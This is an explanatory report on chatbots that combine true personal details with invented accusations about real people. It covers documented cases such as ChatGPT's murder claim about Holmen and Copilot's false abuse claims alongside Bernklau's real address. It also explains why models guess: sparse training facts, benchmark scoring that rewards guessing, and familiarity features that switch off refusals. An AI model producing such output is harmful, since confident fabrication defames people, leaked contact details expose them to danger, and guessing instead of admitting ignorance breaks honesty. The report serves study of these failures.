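# When chatbots combine true private details with false claims about real people

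## What does it mean for a chatbot to mix true private details with invented claims?

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. The chatbot answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to murder the third. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number of his sons, according to the complaint that noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy organisation, filed on his behalf.

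Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that produce text by statistical prediction. Their answers about people, both private and famous, sometimes combine accurate personal details with baseless accusations, and the model produces both through the same process of prediction.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. The result depends on billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides this process into stages. Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text from across the internet. In pre-training, a computer goes through that text, compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that actually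 comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After billions or trillions of examples, the model can continue almost any text fluently. In post-training, developers refine the model on smaller datasets and reward the kinds of answers people prefer, so that it acts as an assistant instead of only continuing text.

When somebody asks a question, the software gives the model the question as the beginning of a text. The model computes probabilities for the next word, and the software picks a word, usually one of the likelier ones, and adds it to the text. They repeat this with the longer text until the answer is complete. The answer about Holmen described "two young boys, aged 7 and 10". A number almost has to follow the word "aged", and the model assigns probabilities to numbers whether or not any training document recorded the children's ages.

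Next-word prediction does not separate remembered facts from inventions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that pre-training text has no true-or-false labels, only examples of fluent language. A word can be highly probable because the training text stated the fact many times or because that kind of word usually appears in that kind of sentence, and the two cases look alike to the reader.

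In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) predict errors in any model that developers fit to the overall distribution of language, whatever its architecture. They therefore reject the word-by-word method itself as the explanation, and they point out that people also speak one word at a time.

Readers can't tell from the finished text alone which claims are true, but the model's internal activity, which they don't see, may partly show it. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, had two small open models complete 12,293 factual sentences and sorted the wrong answers by whether they depended on the name in the sentence. Asked for Brenda Johnston's birthplace, a model with no information about her might answer "Portland", with little influence from her name. Barack Obama's name,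 by contrast, often appears near "Chicago", an association that helps a model answer some questions about him but leads to a wrong answer about where he was born. Detectors that read the internal activity of one of the models, LLaMA-3-8B, scored 0.86 to 0.93 at catching errors like the Johnston one and 0.48 to 0.69 on errors like the Obama one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activity mostly shows whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the output is true. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports a more hopeful result, an internal separation between facts that a model recalls correctly and facts that it does not, which held up when the surrounding text changed.

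### The basic terms

A model hallucinates when it produces a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by its training data or sources. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Memorisation is the storing of specific training text or facts in a model's weights, so that the model can reproduce them. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, for instance, because it appears in so many documents. *PANOPTICON* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, to mean word-for-word reproduction of training text, which is especially common for rare or distinctive passages. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, also focuses on passages that a model repeats verbatim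 when a user supplies the right trigger. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, uses a wider definition that covers any link between a person, a property and a value that someone can recover by querying the model. This definition suits answers like Holmen's better, since a model could store the link between a man and his home town without being able to recite any sentence about him.

Retrieval means fetching web pages or documents while answering, rather than relying on the model's weights. It is part of the system around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, which adds a chat interface, web access and other components. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) describe asking ChatGPT's "deep research" mode, which carries out long web searches, about a particular person. It found the name of that person's pet cat in a comment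 embedded in the code of a web page. Pet names matter because websites use them in security questions for resetting passwords.

A true detail can also come from the conversation. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that Holmen had entered his brother's name into ChatGPT on the same day, and that noyb has conceded the earlier searches could have influenced the answer about his children. So a correct detail does not prove that the model had memorised it.

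European law, chiefly the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Whether information qualifies depends on context. Magnussen and Böhme (2026), in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, give the example of a disease, whose name alone is not personal data, although "X has cancer" is. Most technical papers use a narrower term, personally identifiable information (PII), which covers such things as names, addresses and phone numbers. Software that scans text for PII can detect a phone number (although, as Magnussen and Böhme note, it cannot distinguish a person's number from a business's), but it is not designed to flag the statement that a man has three sons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that an invented claim is itself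 personal data, while other lawyers want to draw distinctions.

### What counts as a mixed answer

A model gives a mixed answer when it combines at least one true personal detail about an identifiable person with at least one invented claim about them. The most important invented claims are accusations, and the table sorts answers by whether the detail is true and whether the accusation is true.

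| | Accusation true, or none made | Accusation false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Personal detail true** | An accurate report, if there is an accusation. A plain privacy leak, if there is none and the detail was private, as with the pet cat's name. | A mixed answer, as with Holmen: right home town, invented murders. |
| **Personal detail false** | A garbled report, such as a real conviction with the wrong home town attached. | A plain falsehood, with nothing accurate in it beyond the name. |

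The name that the user typed does not count as a detail. If it did, every false claim about a named person would be a mixed answer and the category would be useless. A false claim can contain very little truth. In one case that Magnussen and Böhme list, a model generated the claim that a former student had accused Jonathan Turley of sexual harassment, and cited a *Washington Post* article, complete with a date. Turley had no connection with any such harassment, and the citation was also made up.

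The true detail need not be a secret, however. Brian Hood exposed a bribery scandal at Australia's Reserve Bank, and a model's output falsely described him as a criminal convicted in the same scandal. His connection with the scandal was real and public. Magnussen and Böhme classify false statements about people into eight kinds of error, and they call this one a failure of "role", in which the output misstates what a person had to do with a real event. Such an error always produces a mixed answer, because the output includes the person's true link to the event.

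An invented claim can combine real facts about different people. Magnussen and Böhme describe an output that attributed the real terms of two American senators called Grundy, who served a century apart, to one man. This report counts such a claim as invented because it is not true of the person it describes. Out-of-date claims are different because they used to be true. A model that describes Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister in December 2024, nearly two years after her resignation, is wrong, but some researchers would not call the error a hallucination.

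Mixed answers vary widely in how much private information they reveal. The one about Holmen named a city and included some facts about his family. In the same month, Microsoft's Bing Copilot falsely described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as a confessed child abuser. According to Magnussen and Böhme, the answer also included his phone number and home address.

### Three ways the mixture might do extra harm

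A false accusation can ruin someone on its own, and a leaked address is a problem even without an accusation. The case for treating mixed answers as a separate subject depends on the two together doing more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. There are three proposed reasons to think they do, all plausible, but plausibility alone doesn't establish them.

One effect of the true details is to identify the target. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, a 2026 article by Jansen and Per Meyerdierks, argues that the answer about Holmen identified him because it contained his full name and elements that resembled his real life. How much the details add presumably depends on the name. There are several well-known Michael Jordans, so a birthplace or profession settles which one an accusation is about. A name as rare as Arve Hjalmar Holmen may be almost enough to identify him on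 its own.

The true details may also make the false claim more believable. Holmen expressed this fear in noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), saying that some people think there is "no smoke without fire" and that he was most scared that someone might believe the story. Supposedly, a reader who sees that the town and the children are right infers that the rest also came from a real source. But this only works on readers who know the details or check them, and the readers who know a family best also know that nobody has murdered the sons. Magnussen and Böhme cite research showing that fluent, consistent text leads many users to believe what a model generates, but that is evidence about fluency. To isolate the effect of true details, an experimenter would have to show people the same accusation with and without them.

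Finally, the details may tell a hostile reader where to find the person. Doxxing is publishing someone's address or phone number without consent, in a way that exposes them to harm. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) identifies birthdays, email addresses and home addresses as especially prone to leak from current models, and warns that leaked data could help someone identify, locate or impersonate a real person. An accusation of child abuse might give a stranger a reason to go to someone's home, which an address alone would not, and in Bernklau's case the same chatbot generated both. The concern applies much less to Holmen, because the answer named his city, Trondheim, but no street. Testing this concern would require evidence that people have acted on such answers, or at least evidence from comparable kinds of exposure.

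### Two literatures that seldom meet

Technical research offers limited help with these claims because it has mostly studied leakage and falsehood separately. According to *PANOPTICON*, memorisation became the primary focus of privacy researchers who worked on language models. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and found that 48.4% dealt with the leakage of training data and another 43.6% with the exposure of users' chats. They consider this focus far too narrow and propose five types of privacy incident to broaden it. But all five involve true information reaching, or being worked out by, someone who should not have it, so none of them covers a false accusation.

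Magnussen and Böhme call the accuracy of personal data a blind spot. They reviewed several widely cited surveys of privacy in language models and found that none discussed it, although one listed hallucination as a risk and another covered the GDPR's right to be forgotten. Their opinion paper covers only a handful of surveys and is not a systematic review, but Mireshghallah and Li's much larger count is consistent with their finding. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, also separates accuracy from privacy. It files cases that combine true private details with false claims under false and misleading information rather than privacy. Legal scholars have paid more attention to accuracy, mainly because the GDPR has a rule on it.

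Magnussen and Böhme's classification covers the errors in a mixed answer but not the true details beside them, such as a correct phone number. A test for leakage would score the Holmen answer only for revealing a town and a number of sons, which are minor disclosures, while a test that counts factual errors would treat the invented murders the same as a wrong birthday. There are also few documented cases of false statements about people from which to build a better test. Magnussen and Böhme found very few in three incident databases, noyb's complaints and the legal and technical literature. In many of those, someone had complained to the provider or taken legal action, and Magnussen and Böhme believe that many more cases never become public.

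## What happened in the documented cases?

noyb published a screenshot of the answer that ChatGPT gave Holmen, so his case shows better than most how the true and false parts of a mixed answer fit together. Most of the others survive as quotations in news reports and legal documents.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Holmen typed "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" and got an answer that reads like a summary of an old news story. The BBC reproduces the text, which describes him as a Norwegian who "gained attention due to a tragic event". According to the answer, his two young boys were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and a court convicted him of murdering them and of attempting to murder a third son. His supposed sentence was 21 years in prison, Norway's maximum penalty. The answer ends with the community's shock, the wide media coverage and the mental health issues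 that the case supposedly raised.

No such case exists, and noyb's complaint states that nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But he does come from Trondheim and has three sons, and he told the BBC that the chatbot got their age gap roughly right. The answer introduces him as the father of two and reaches the correct total only by adding a third son as the victim of an attempted murder. Deleting the false sentences would therefore also remove the correct number of sons.

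Holmen made several searches that day, and noyb told the BBC that they produced "multiple different stories that were all incorrect". Only the murder story became public.

Accounts of the case mention nobody who believed the answer, or who even saw it before Holmen publicised it. The complaint describes the damage to his private life as a possibility. Smith (2025), in *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him*, quotes the complaint's warning about what would follow if the outputs "were reproduced or somehow leaked in his community". The case documents his distress and his fear that somebody might believe the story.

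In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and to consider fining the company. OpenAI replied that it was still reviewing the complaint, which concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that the product had since gained web search. noyb agrees that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after this change, but objects that the false data may still be in the system and that Holmen cannot check because OpenAI does not answer requests for access.

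### Martin Bernklau

Martin Bernklau, a journalist in the German city of Tübingen, spent decades reporting on trials at the local court and later wrote a culture blog. In August 2024 he saw an advert for Microsoft's chatbot Copilot and entered his name and town to find out what people thought of his articles. He described the result in a German television report, which the video-translation platform alugha hosts with an English transcript.

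Copilot described Bernklau as a 54-year-old who faced charges of abusing children and wards. Another answer called him a 37-year-old drug addict from a different town, with a criminal record, who had escaped from custody and taken a hostage. Other answers called him a fugitive from a psychiatric institution and a swindler who preyed on the bereaved. These descriptions, which gave conflicting ages, fit a series of defendants whom Bernklau recognised. "They were all court cases I wrote about," he told Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick (2024), in *AI hallucinations caused artificial intelligence to falsely describe these people as criminals*.

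When Bernklau asked whether he was really a convicted father, Copilot confirmed that he was a father and added that it was unfortunate for someone with such a criminal past to have a family. It also gave his real address, his telephone number and directions to his home. Heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* says that it gave the directions on request. Bernklau had typed "Tübingen" himself, so the town is not evidence of what information the system already had, but he had not typed the address or the number.

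He wrote to the public prosecutor in Tübingen and to the regional data protection officer. Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick report that neither replied for weeks, so he took the story to the press. His criminal complaint failed because prosecutors could find no real person to treat as the author, heise online reports. A Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, and the accusations disappeared. Three days later, according to the television report, Copilot was producing them again.

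When the television reporters asked Microsoft for comment, the company referred them to its terms of use, which exclude liability for Copilot's answers and, according to an AI expert in the programme, describe the product as meant only for entertainment. Bernklau's lawyer sent a cease-and-desist letter and received no response. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) reports that by 22 September Copilot had a prepared reply to questions about him, which described the error and said he was not guilty of any of the crimes. Bernklau said that by November Copilot and ChatGPT both blocked his name completely, which also keeps users from finding his journalism through them. His lawyer warned him that a lawsuit could take years and cost a great deal without achieving anything. *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) notes that his attempt at legal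 action initially failed.

### Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley

*Ground-breaking AI defamation case* (Kelly, 2023) recounts that Brian Hood worked for Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's Reserve Bank, in the early 2000s and alerted the authorities to bribery there. Two decades later, when he was mayor of Hepburn Shire, north-west of Melbourne, ChatGPT was describing him as one of the criminals. According to Startup Daily, the chatbot claimed that he had admitted his part in a plot to bribe a foreign official and had gone to prison for it.

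Hood learned of the claim from his constituents, according to Prakash (2023), so in his case other people had read it. On 21 March 2023 his lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the errors, as Australian law requires before a defamation suit. He later dropped the action because it was too expensive. The law firm O'Brien Solicitors writes in a fact sheet that the output changed after his complaint. The firm adds that OpenAI had at first resisted liability, arguing that users' prompts trigger the outputs and that users are responsible for checking them.

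ChatGPT produced both the false harassment claim about Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, and the invented *Washington Post* article in response to a test query. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company tries to be as transparent as possible when people sign up for ChatGPT, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

Clayton Utz's *It's not a lie, says generative AI* reports that Microsoft's Bing, which could search the web, repeated the accusation when somebody gave it the same query. As proof, Bing cited an opinion piece Turley had written about being falsely accused by ChatGPT. Web access had the opposite effect for Bernklau. When a journalist at The Decoder asked Copilot about him after the broadcast, it used the news coverage to answer that an AI system had falsely labelled him.

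### Three cases involving Google

Google's AI Overviews are summaries written by a language model. They often appear above the ordinary search results, so people see them without choosing to consult a chatbot. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert because of one of these summaries.

MacIsaac was due to play on 19 December 2025 for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax. Somebody there searched for his name, and the overview falsely listed him as convicted of sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, and as being on the national sex offender registry. Godin reports in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation* that the false claims appeared in a biography of him, and that the band council cancelled the concert. MacIsaac recalled in Mixmag's *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after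 AI wrongly identifies him* that he found out when the chief wrote that the community could not have him there because of his "past criminal convictions".

The convictions belonged to another man, in Newfoundland, who MacIsaac has said shares his last name. The First Nation apologised publicly, saying it had relied on an "AI-assisted search". In rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026), MacIsaac said that when he performed elsewhere a few days after learning of the summary, he feared for his safety because of what Google had called him. Google responded in December that its summaries change frequently and that it uses such mistakes to improve the system. In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million, stating in his claim that it had neither contacted him nor apologised. He ended the lawsuit on 29 July, according to *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*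 (Powless, 2026).

James Keene, an American author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, makes similar allegations in an ongoing suit. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises his complaint. It alleges that in May 2025 AI Overviews stated that Keene was serving life without parole and cited Wikipedia, although the Wikipedia article said no such thing, and that a later version attributed the sentence to the murders of three women. Keene complained to Google at least three times that spring and summer, and says the company apologised privately for an "unknown error". The life sentence allegedly reappeared on 15 June 2026, this time with a location in Butner, North Carolina, and in late September an overview allegedly called him a former drug-dealing "kingpin". None of this has been proved in court. According to Mealey's' *Parties Brief Court On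 AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025), the disputed output combined the life sentence with a past drug conviction. Bot Mutiny reports that Keene denies the murders, any dealing in guns and being a "kingpin", but doesn't mention him denying the drug conviction.

In July 2026 a court also refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The suit concerns false claims about sexual and financial crimes that were not based on any real event.

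### Eight kinds of error

Magnussen and Böhme sort false statements about people into eight types of error. One answer can contain several types.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact | The claim has nothing behind it, and may come with an invented reference. | Holmen's murders; the harassment claim about Turley |
| Role | The event is real, but the person's part in it changes. | Hood, from whistleblower to convict; Bernklau, from reporter to defendant |
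| Relation | Two people or organisations have a real connection, but the output changes its nature. | The radio host Mark Walters received an award from a gun-rights foundation and became its treasurer in the output. |
| Identity | The output confuses or merges people with the same or similar names. | The actor Michael Jordan, with the athlete's birthplace |
| Time | A date shifts, or old information appears as current. | Cristiano Ronaldo, still at Real Madrid in 2019 |
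| Location | The place is wrong. | Barack Obama, born in Kenya |
| Context | True information moves into the wrong setting. | Bob Marley's lyric about shooting a sheriff, presented as a remark in an interview |
| Inference | The output draws an unsupported conclusion or passes a moral judgement. | A woman described as a mother because she is a woman |

Their paper does not cover MacIsaac or Keene. MacIsaac's case is plainly an identity error. Keene's is less certain, but the television series about him, *Black Bird*, shows him befriending a suspected serial killer in prison to obtain a confession. The overview may therefore have swapped the two men's roles and given Keene the other man's life sentence. Copilot's answers about Bernklau contain an inference error as well as a role error, because they called it regrettable that such a man had a family, which is a moral judgement.

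A role error, as in Hood's case, always includes the person's true link to the event. Bernklau's name, too, had appeared with those trials. Relation errors also depend on a true connection, because Magnussen and Böhme count a connection that never existed as an error of fact. None of this explains why Bernklau's address and phone number were included, since a chatbot can mistake a reporter for a defendant without them.

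When an AI system confuses two people with the same name, its output usually includes true details about both. The overview about MacIsaac combined a fiddler's biography with the criminal record of a man from Newfoundland. If it had described only the man from Newfoundland, it would have been an accurate summary of the wrong person, and the band council might have noticed that he was not a musician.

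A purely invented claim needs nothing true except the person's name. The claim about Turley could have been made about any other professor, and the claims about Starbuck didn't require a real crime. Holmen's case is unusual because the answer also includes true details about his town and his sons. Magnussen and Böhme classify it under "fact", along with Turley's, because the answer isn't based on a real murder and nobody has identified a namesake who committed one. Since neither a role swap nor a namesake accounts for the true details, they must have another explanation.

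Role errors also give some indication of who is at risk. heise online points out that lawyers, judges and other journalists work as close to crime as Bernklau did. Politicians can be at risk just from commenting on a scandal. Clyde Vanel, a member of the New York State Assembly, called for another politician to resign over sexual harassment. A model's output wrongly identified Vanel as the accused and included a false claim that he had lost his committee assignments.

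The kinds of error also differ in how easily a reader can catch them with a search. A search for the article about Turley finds nothing, which is a good reason to doubt the claim. A search for Hood and the bribery scandal finds genuine news reports that mention both, so the reader has to read closely enough to see whether he took part in the bribery or reported it.

### How the cases came to light

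Holmen and Bernklau discovered the accusations by looking themselves up. Constituents told Hood, and a chief told MacIsaac why his concert had been cancelled. If the council had written only that its plans had changed, MacIsaac would never have learned the reason. Employers and landlords often turn people down without giving a reason, so a chatbot's false answer could easily harm an applicant who never finds out about it. Magnussen and Böhme likewise warn that such errors can occur without the affected person's knowledge when a third party processes the data.

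Even a person who discovers the false claims may not create a public record of them. Bernklau went to the press only after weeks without a reply from the authorities. Most of the people in these cases had some experience with publicity, as a journalist, a mayor, a law professor, a touring musician and the subject of a television series. Holmen had none, but noyb helped him. A private person without such help might take a screenshot, complain to the company and do nothing more.

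These cases can't show how often chatbots make false claims about real people, because they don't tell us how many answers chatbots give about real people or how many of those are false. They also can't show what share of false answers contain true details. noyb based its complaint partly on the mixture of real and invented details, and a lawyer looking for a strong case would prefer an answer that unmistakably describes the client. Mixed answers would therefore be prominent among the known cases even if they were rare. The same selection favours false accusations of serious crimes, such as murder and child abuse, over minor errors such as wrong birthdays.

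Much of the detail comes from the people who complained. MacIsaac withdrew his suit, and Keene's allegations remain unproven. Reports also differ on smaller points, such as whether Copilot accused Bernklau of cheating widows or widowers.

The eight kinds of error are also based on little evidence. Magnussen and Böhme found so few real cases that they added known problems from the research literature and made up some of their examples, with people called Alice, Bob and Eve. They began with five kinds, expanded the list to eight after talking to experts, and expect to revise it again. The list is useful for describing an answer, but the number of real cases under each heading doesn't show which errors models make most often.

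The cases show that such answers occur in products from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and that at least one led people to act against an innocent man. To learn how often this happens, researchers would have to choose a sample of people in advance, ask several systems about each of them and check the answers against the truth. Magnussen and Böhme plan a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for errors about people. They also suggest a public database where users could submit errors. The database would reveal more cases, but it would still miss people who never see what a chatbot has written about them.

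## Why does a model know some facts about a person and invent others?

Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, completed his doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. When asked for its title, ChatGPT gave the right university but the wrong year (2002) and the wrong title. Two other chatbots got the university wrong too; one placed the dissertation at Harvard and the other at MIT. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which Kalai co-wrote, reproduces these answers. ChatGPT's answer is mixed, though harmless. Web pages about a researcher often mention where he studied, but few give the title of his dissertation. The paper's main theorem links this kind of rarity to errors.

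### Facts that follow no pattern

Language has patterns, so a language model can get many things right that never appeared in its training text, such as the spelling of words in a new sentence. Birthdays don't follow such a pattern, since nothing about a person's name or job indicates the day. If the training text didn't state the date, the model has to guess, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

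Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing a model's errors in writing statements with its errors in judging them. In the judging test, half of the statements are true and half are false, and a statement is classed as true if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The model's error rate when it writes is at least roughly twice its error rate in this test. If the training text never mentioned the people concerned, judging statements about their birthdays is like tossing a coin, so half of the answers are wrong. Doubling that error rate gives roughly 100%, so nearly every birthday the model writes for these people will be wrong.

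The proof assumes that all the training text is true. Real training text contains mistakes and rumours, which a model can also learn and repeat, so actual error rates may be higher.

### A floor under the error rate

Using this result requires knowing how often questions will concern facts missing from the training text. Nobody has a list of those facts, but a method devised by the mathematician Alan Turing estimates how often they will come up. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species new to her is about 20%, because many one-off sightings suggest that many species remain unseen.

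Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to facts. They call a question a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training statements. A base model, which has gone through pre-training but not post-training, should get at least roughly that share of arbitrary facts wrong. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

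The model may have memorised many of the birthdays that appear only once in its training data. The number of birthdays that appear once matters because it indicates how many never appear at all.

The exact bound includes three corrections and holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate and N is the number of training statements. E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. For birthdays, E is 364. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, and it is usually small after pre-training. The table works out the bound for birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero.

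| Training statements (N) | Singleton rate | Correction 2/E | Correction for sample size | Error rate is at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 20% | 0.5 points | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 10 million | 20% | 0.5 points | 4.2 points | 15.3% |
| 100 million | 20% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

With 10,000 statements, the correction for sample size would be 90 percentage points, too large for the theorem to guarantee any minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a well-calibrated model can have an error rate close to the theorem's minimum. With 100 million statements, their method would produce such a model with an error rate of no more than about 20.1%.

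A base model guesses because it is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated, in a minimal sense, if her average predicted chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rains. In the birthday example, the model's calibration error, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces statements to which it assigns a probability above 1 in 364 and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero because, if there is a gap, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

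A model can avoid errors by giving up calibration, for example by always answering "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, because anyone could build an error-free system from a database of questions and answers, a calculator and a standard refusal for everything else.

The theorem assumes that each right answer is a random draw, independent of the others, and that it can be written in only one way. It also assumes that users ask about facts in the same proportions as those facts appear in the training text. Birthdays fit the first assumption well, but many personal facts do not. A Norwegian name makes a Norwegian home town more likely, so a guess about the town can do better than chance. For facts with few possible answers, the bound may guarantee nothing. If a person can have between zero and five children, E is 5 and the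 first correction alone is 40 percentage points, twice the singleton rate in the example.

The floor is also an average that gives more weight to people who appear often. Suppose 20 million of the 100 million statements give the birthdays of people who appear only once, while the other 80 million repeat the birthdays of 4 million better-known people 20 times each. Five out of six people then appear only once, but they account for just a fifth of the statements. A model with an overall error rate of 18% could therefore be right about celebrities almost every time and wrong almost every time about people the text never mentions.

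### Why post-training leaves the guesses in place

Developers could use post-training to make a model admit ignorance, and to some extent they do. Kalai and colleagues also argue that the industry's own tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday correctly therefore gains 1/365 of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses ranks above the one that admits uncertainty.

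They checked ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that admitting ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and penalising mistakes accordingly. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is 95% confident has an expected gain of half a point from answering, while one that is 80% confident has an expected loss of one point. The birthday guess would lose almost nine points on average. Web search doesn't remove the problem under ordinary scoring, because a guess still scores at least as well as "I don't know" when the search finds nothing reliable.

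The argument shows what the scoring rewards, but not how much benchmark scores influence the way companies train their models. Other things influence training too. Google's technical report on Gemma 2, for example, says that training examples that encourage refusals improved the models' factual accuracy.

Models differ greatly in how they handle obscure names. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested a panel of models on people with varying degrees of recognition. One group of models often answered "unknown", while another always produced a confident biography, even when nothing in it was true of the person. Since all the models faced the same names, obscurity alone can't explain the invented biographies. How developers trained each model probably matters too.

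### A biography of someone who isn't famous

Suppose a woman runs races for a club in a small town. Twenty pages of race results list her name, town and age group. A local newspaper once mentioned her job, but no page includes her school, spouse or date of birth. A model trained on these pages may well learn her town, because it appears so often with her name. It may or may not have learned her job, and it has no data on the rest.

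If asked only about her town, the model would probably answer correctly, and if asked only about her birthday, it would refuse or guess. But the usual answer to "Who is she?" is a biography, which includes many such details, even ones that no page records. Suppose the model guesses five of them, and each guess has a generous one in five chance of being right. All five will be right about once in 3,000 attempts. So if the model has learned her town and writes a full biography, it will almost certainly mix true and false details.

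OpenAI has argued in its own defence that personal information about private individuals is unlikely to appear in an answer because it is so rare in the training data, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). Rarity probably does make true details less likely to come out, but it also means the model has to guess more of the biography if it answers at all.

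Guesswork also explains why answers vary. Kalai got three different birthdays in three attempts, and noyb said Holmen's searches produced several different stories. A detail the model has learned well should change less between attempts.

However, none of this explains why the model invents accusations. Most mistakes it could make about the runner would be harmless, such as giving the wrong school or birthday.

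### When a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

Chatbots often refuse to answer questions about people they have no information on. To find out how, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku for features, which are patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these features affected one another. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the results.

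They found that refusal is the default. When a user asks a question, a group of features representing "can't answer" becomes active and pushes the model towards replying that it lacks information. If the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for a known person also become active and suppress the refusal. The name "Michael Batkin", which the model has no information about, does not activate them strongly enough, so the model declines to answer.

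To test this explanation, the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin. The model stopped refusing and answered that he plays chess, although it had no more information about him than before.

The same thing can happen without interference. Anthropic reports that when a model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the features for a known person can still become active and mistakenly suppress the refusal. The model then invents a plausible answer.

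For example, the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to name one when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by him too.

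This evidence comes from a handful of prompts and one small commercial model, and Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts. Outside researchers can't rerun the experiment because the company doesn't release Claude's weights. But studies of models with public weights have found similar evidence.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and checked their results on Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a subject "known" if a model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if the model got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into many patterns, to look for patterns that were active for one group and not the other.

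Ferrando and colleagues found such patterns in the middle layers of the models, and the same ones worked for all four kinds of subject. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan". To test whether the patterns affect refusals, they asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown subjects. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the model refuse almost every time, and removing it made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" pattern reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

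They had found the patterns in the base version of the model, which had not been trained to refuse. This suggests that post-training attached refusals to an existing signal of familiarity.

Since Anthropic's study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) has examined the question in Bielik, a Polish model, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) has looked at invention and refusal in smaller models.

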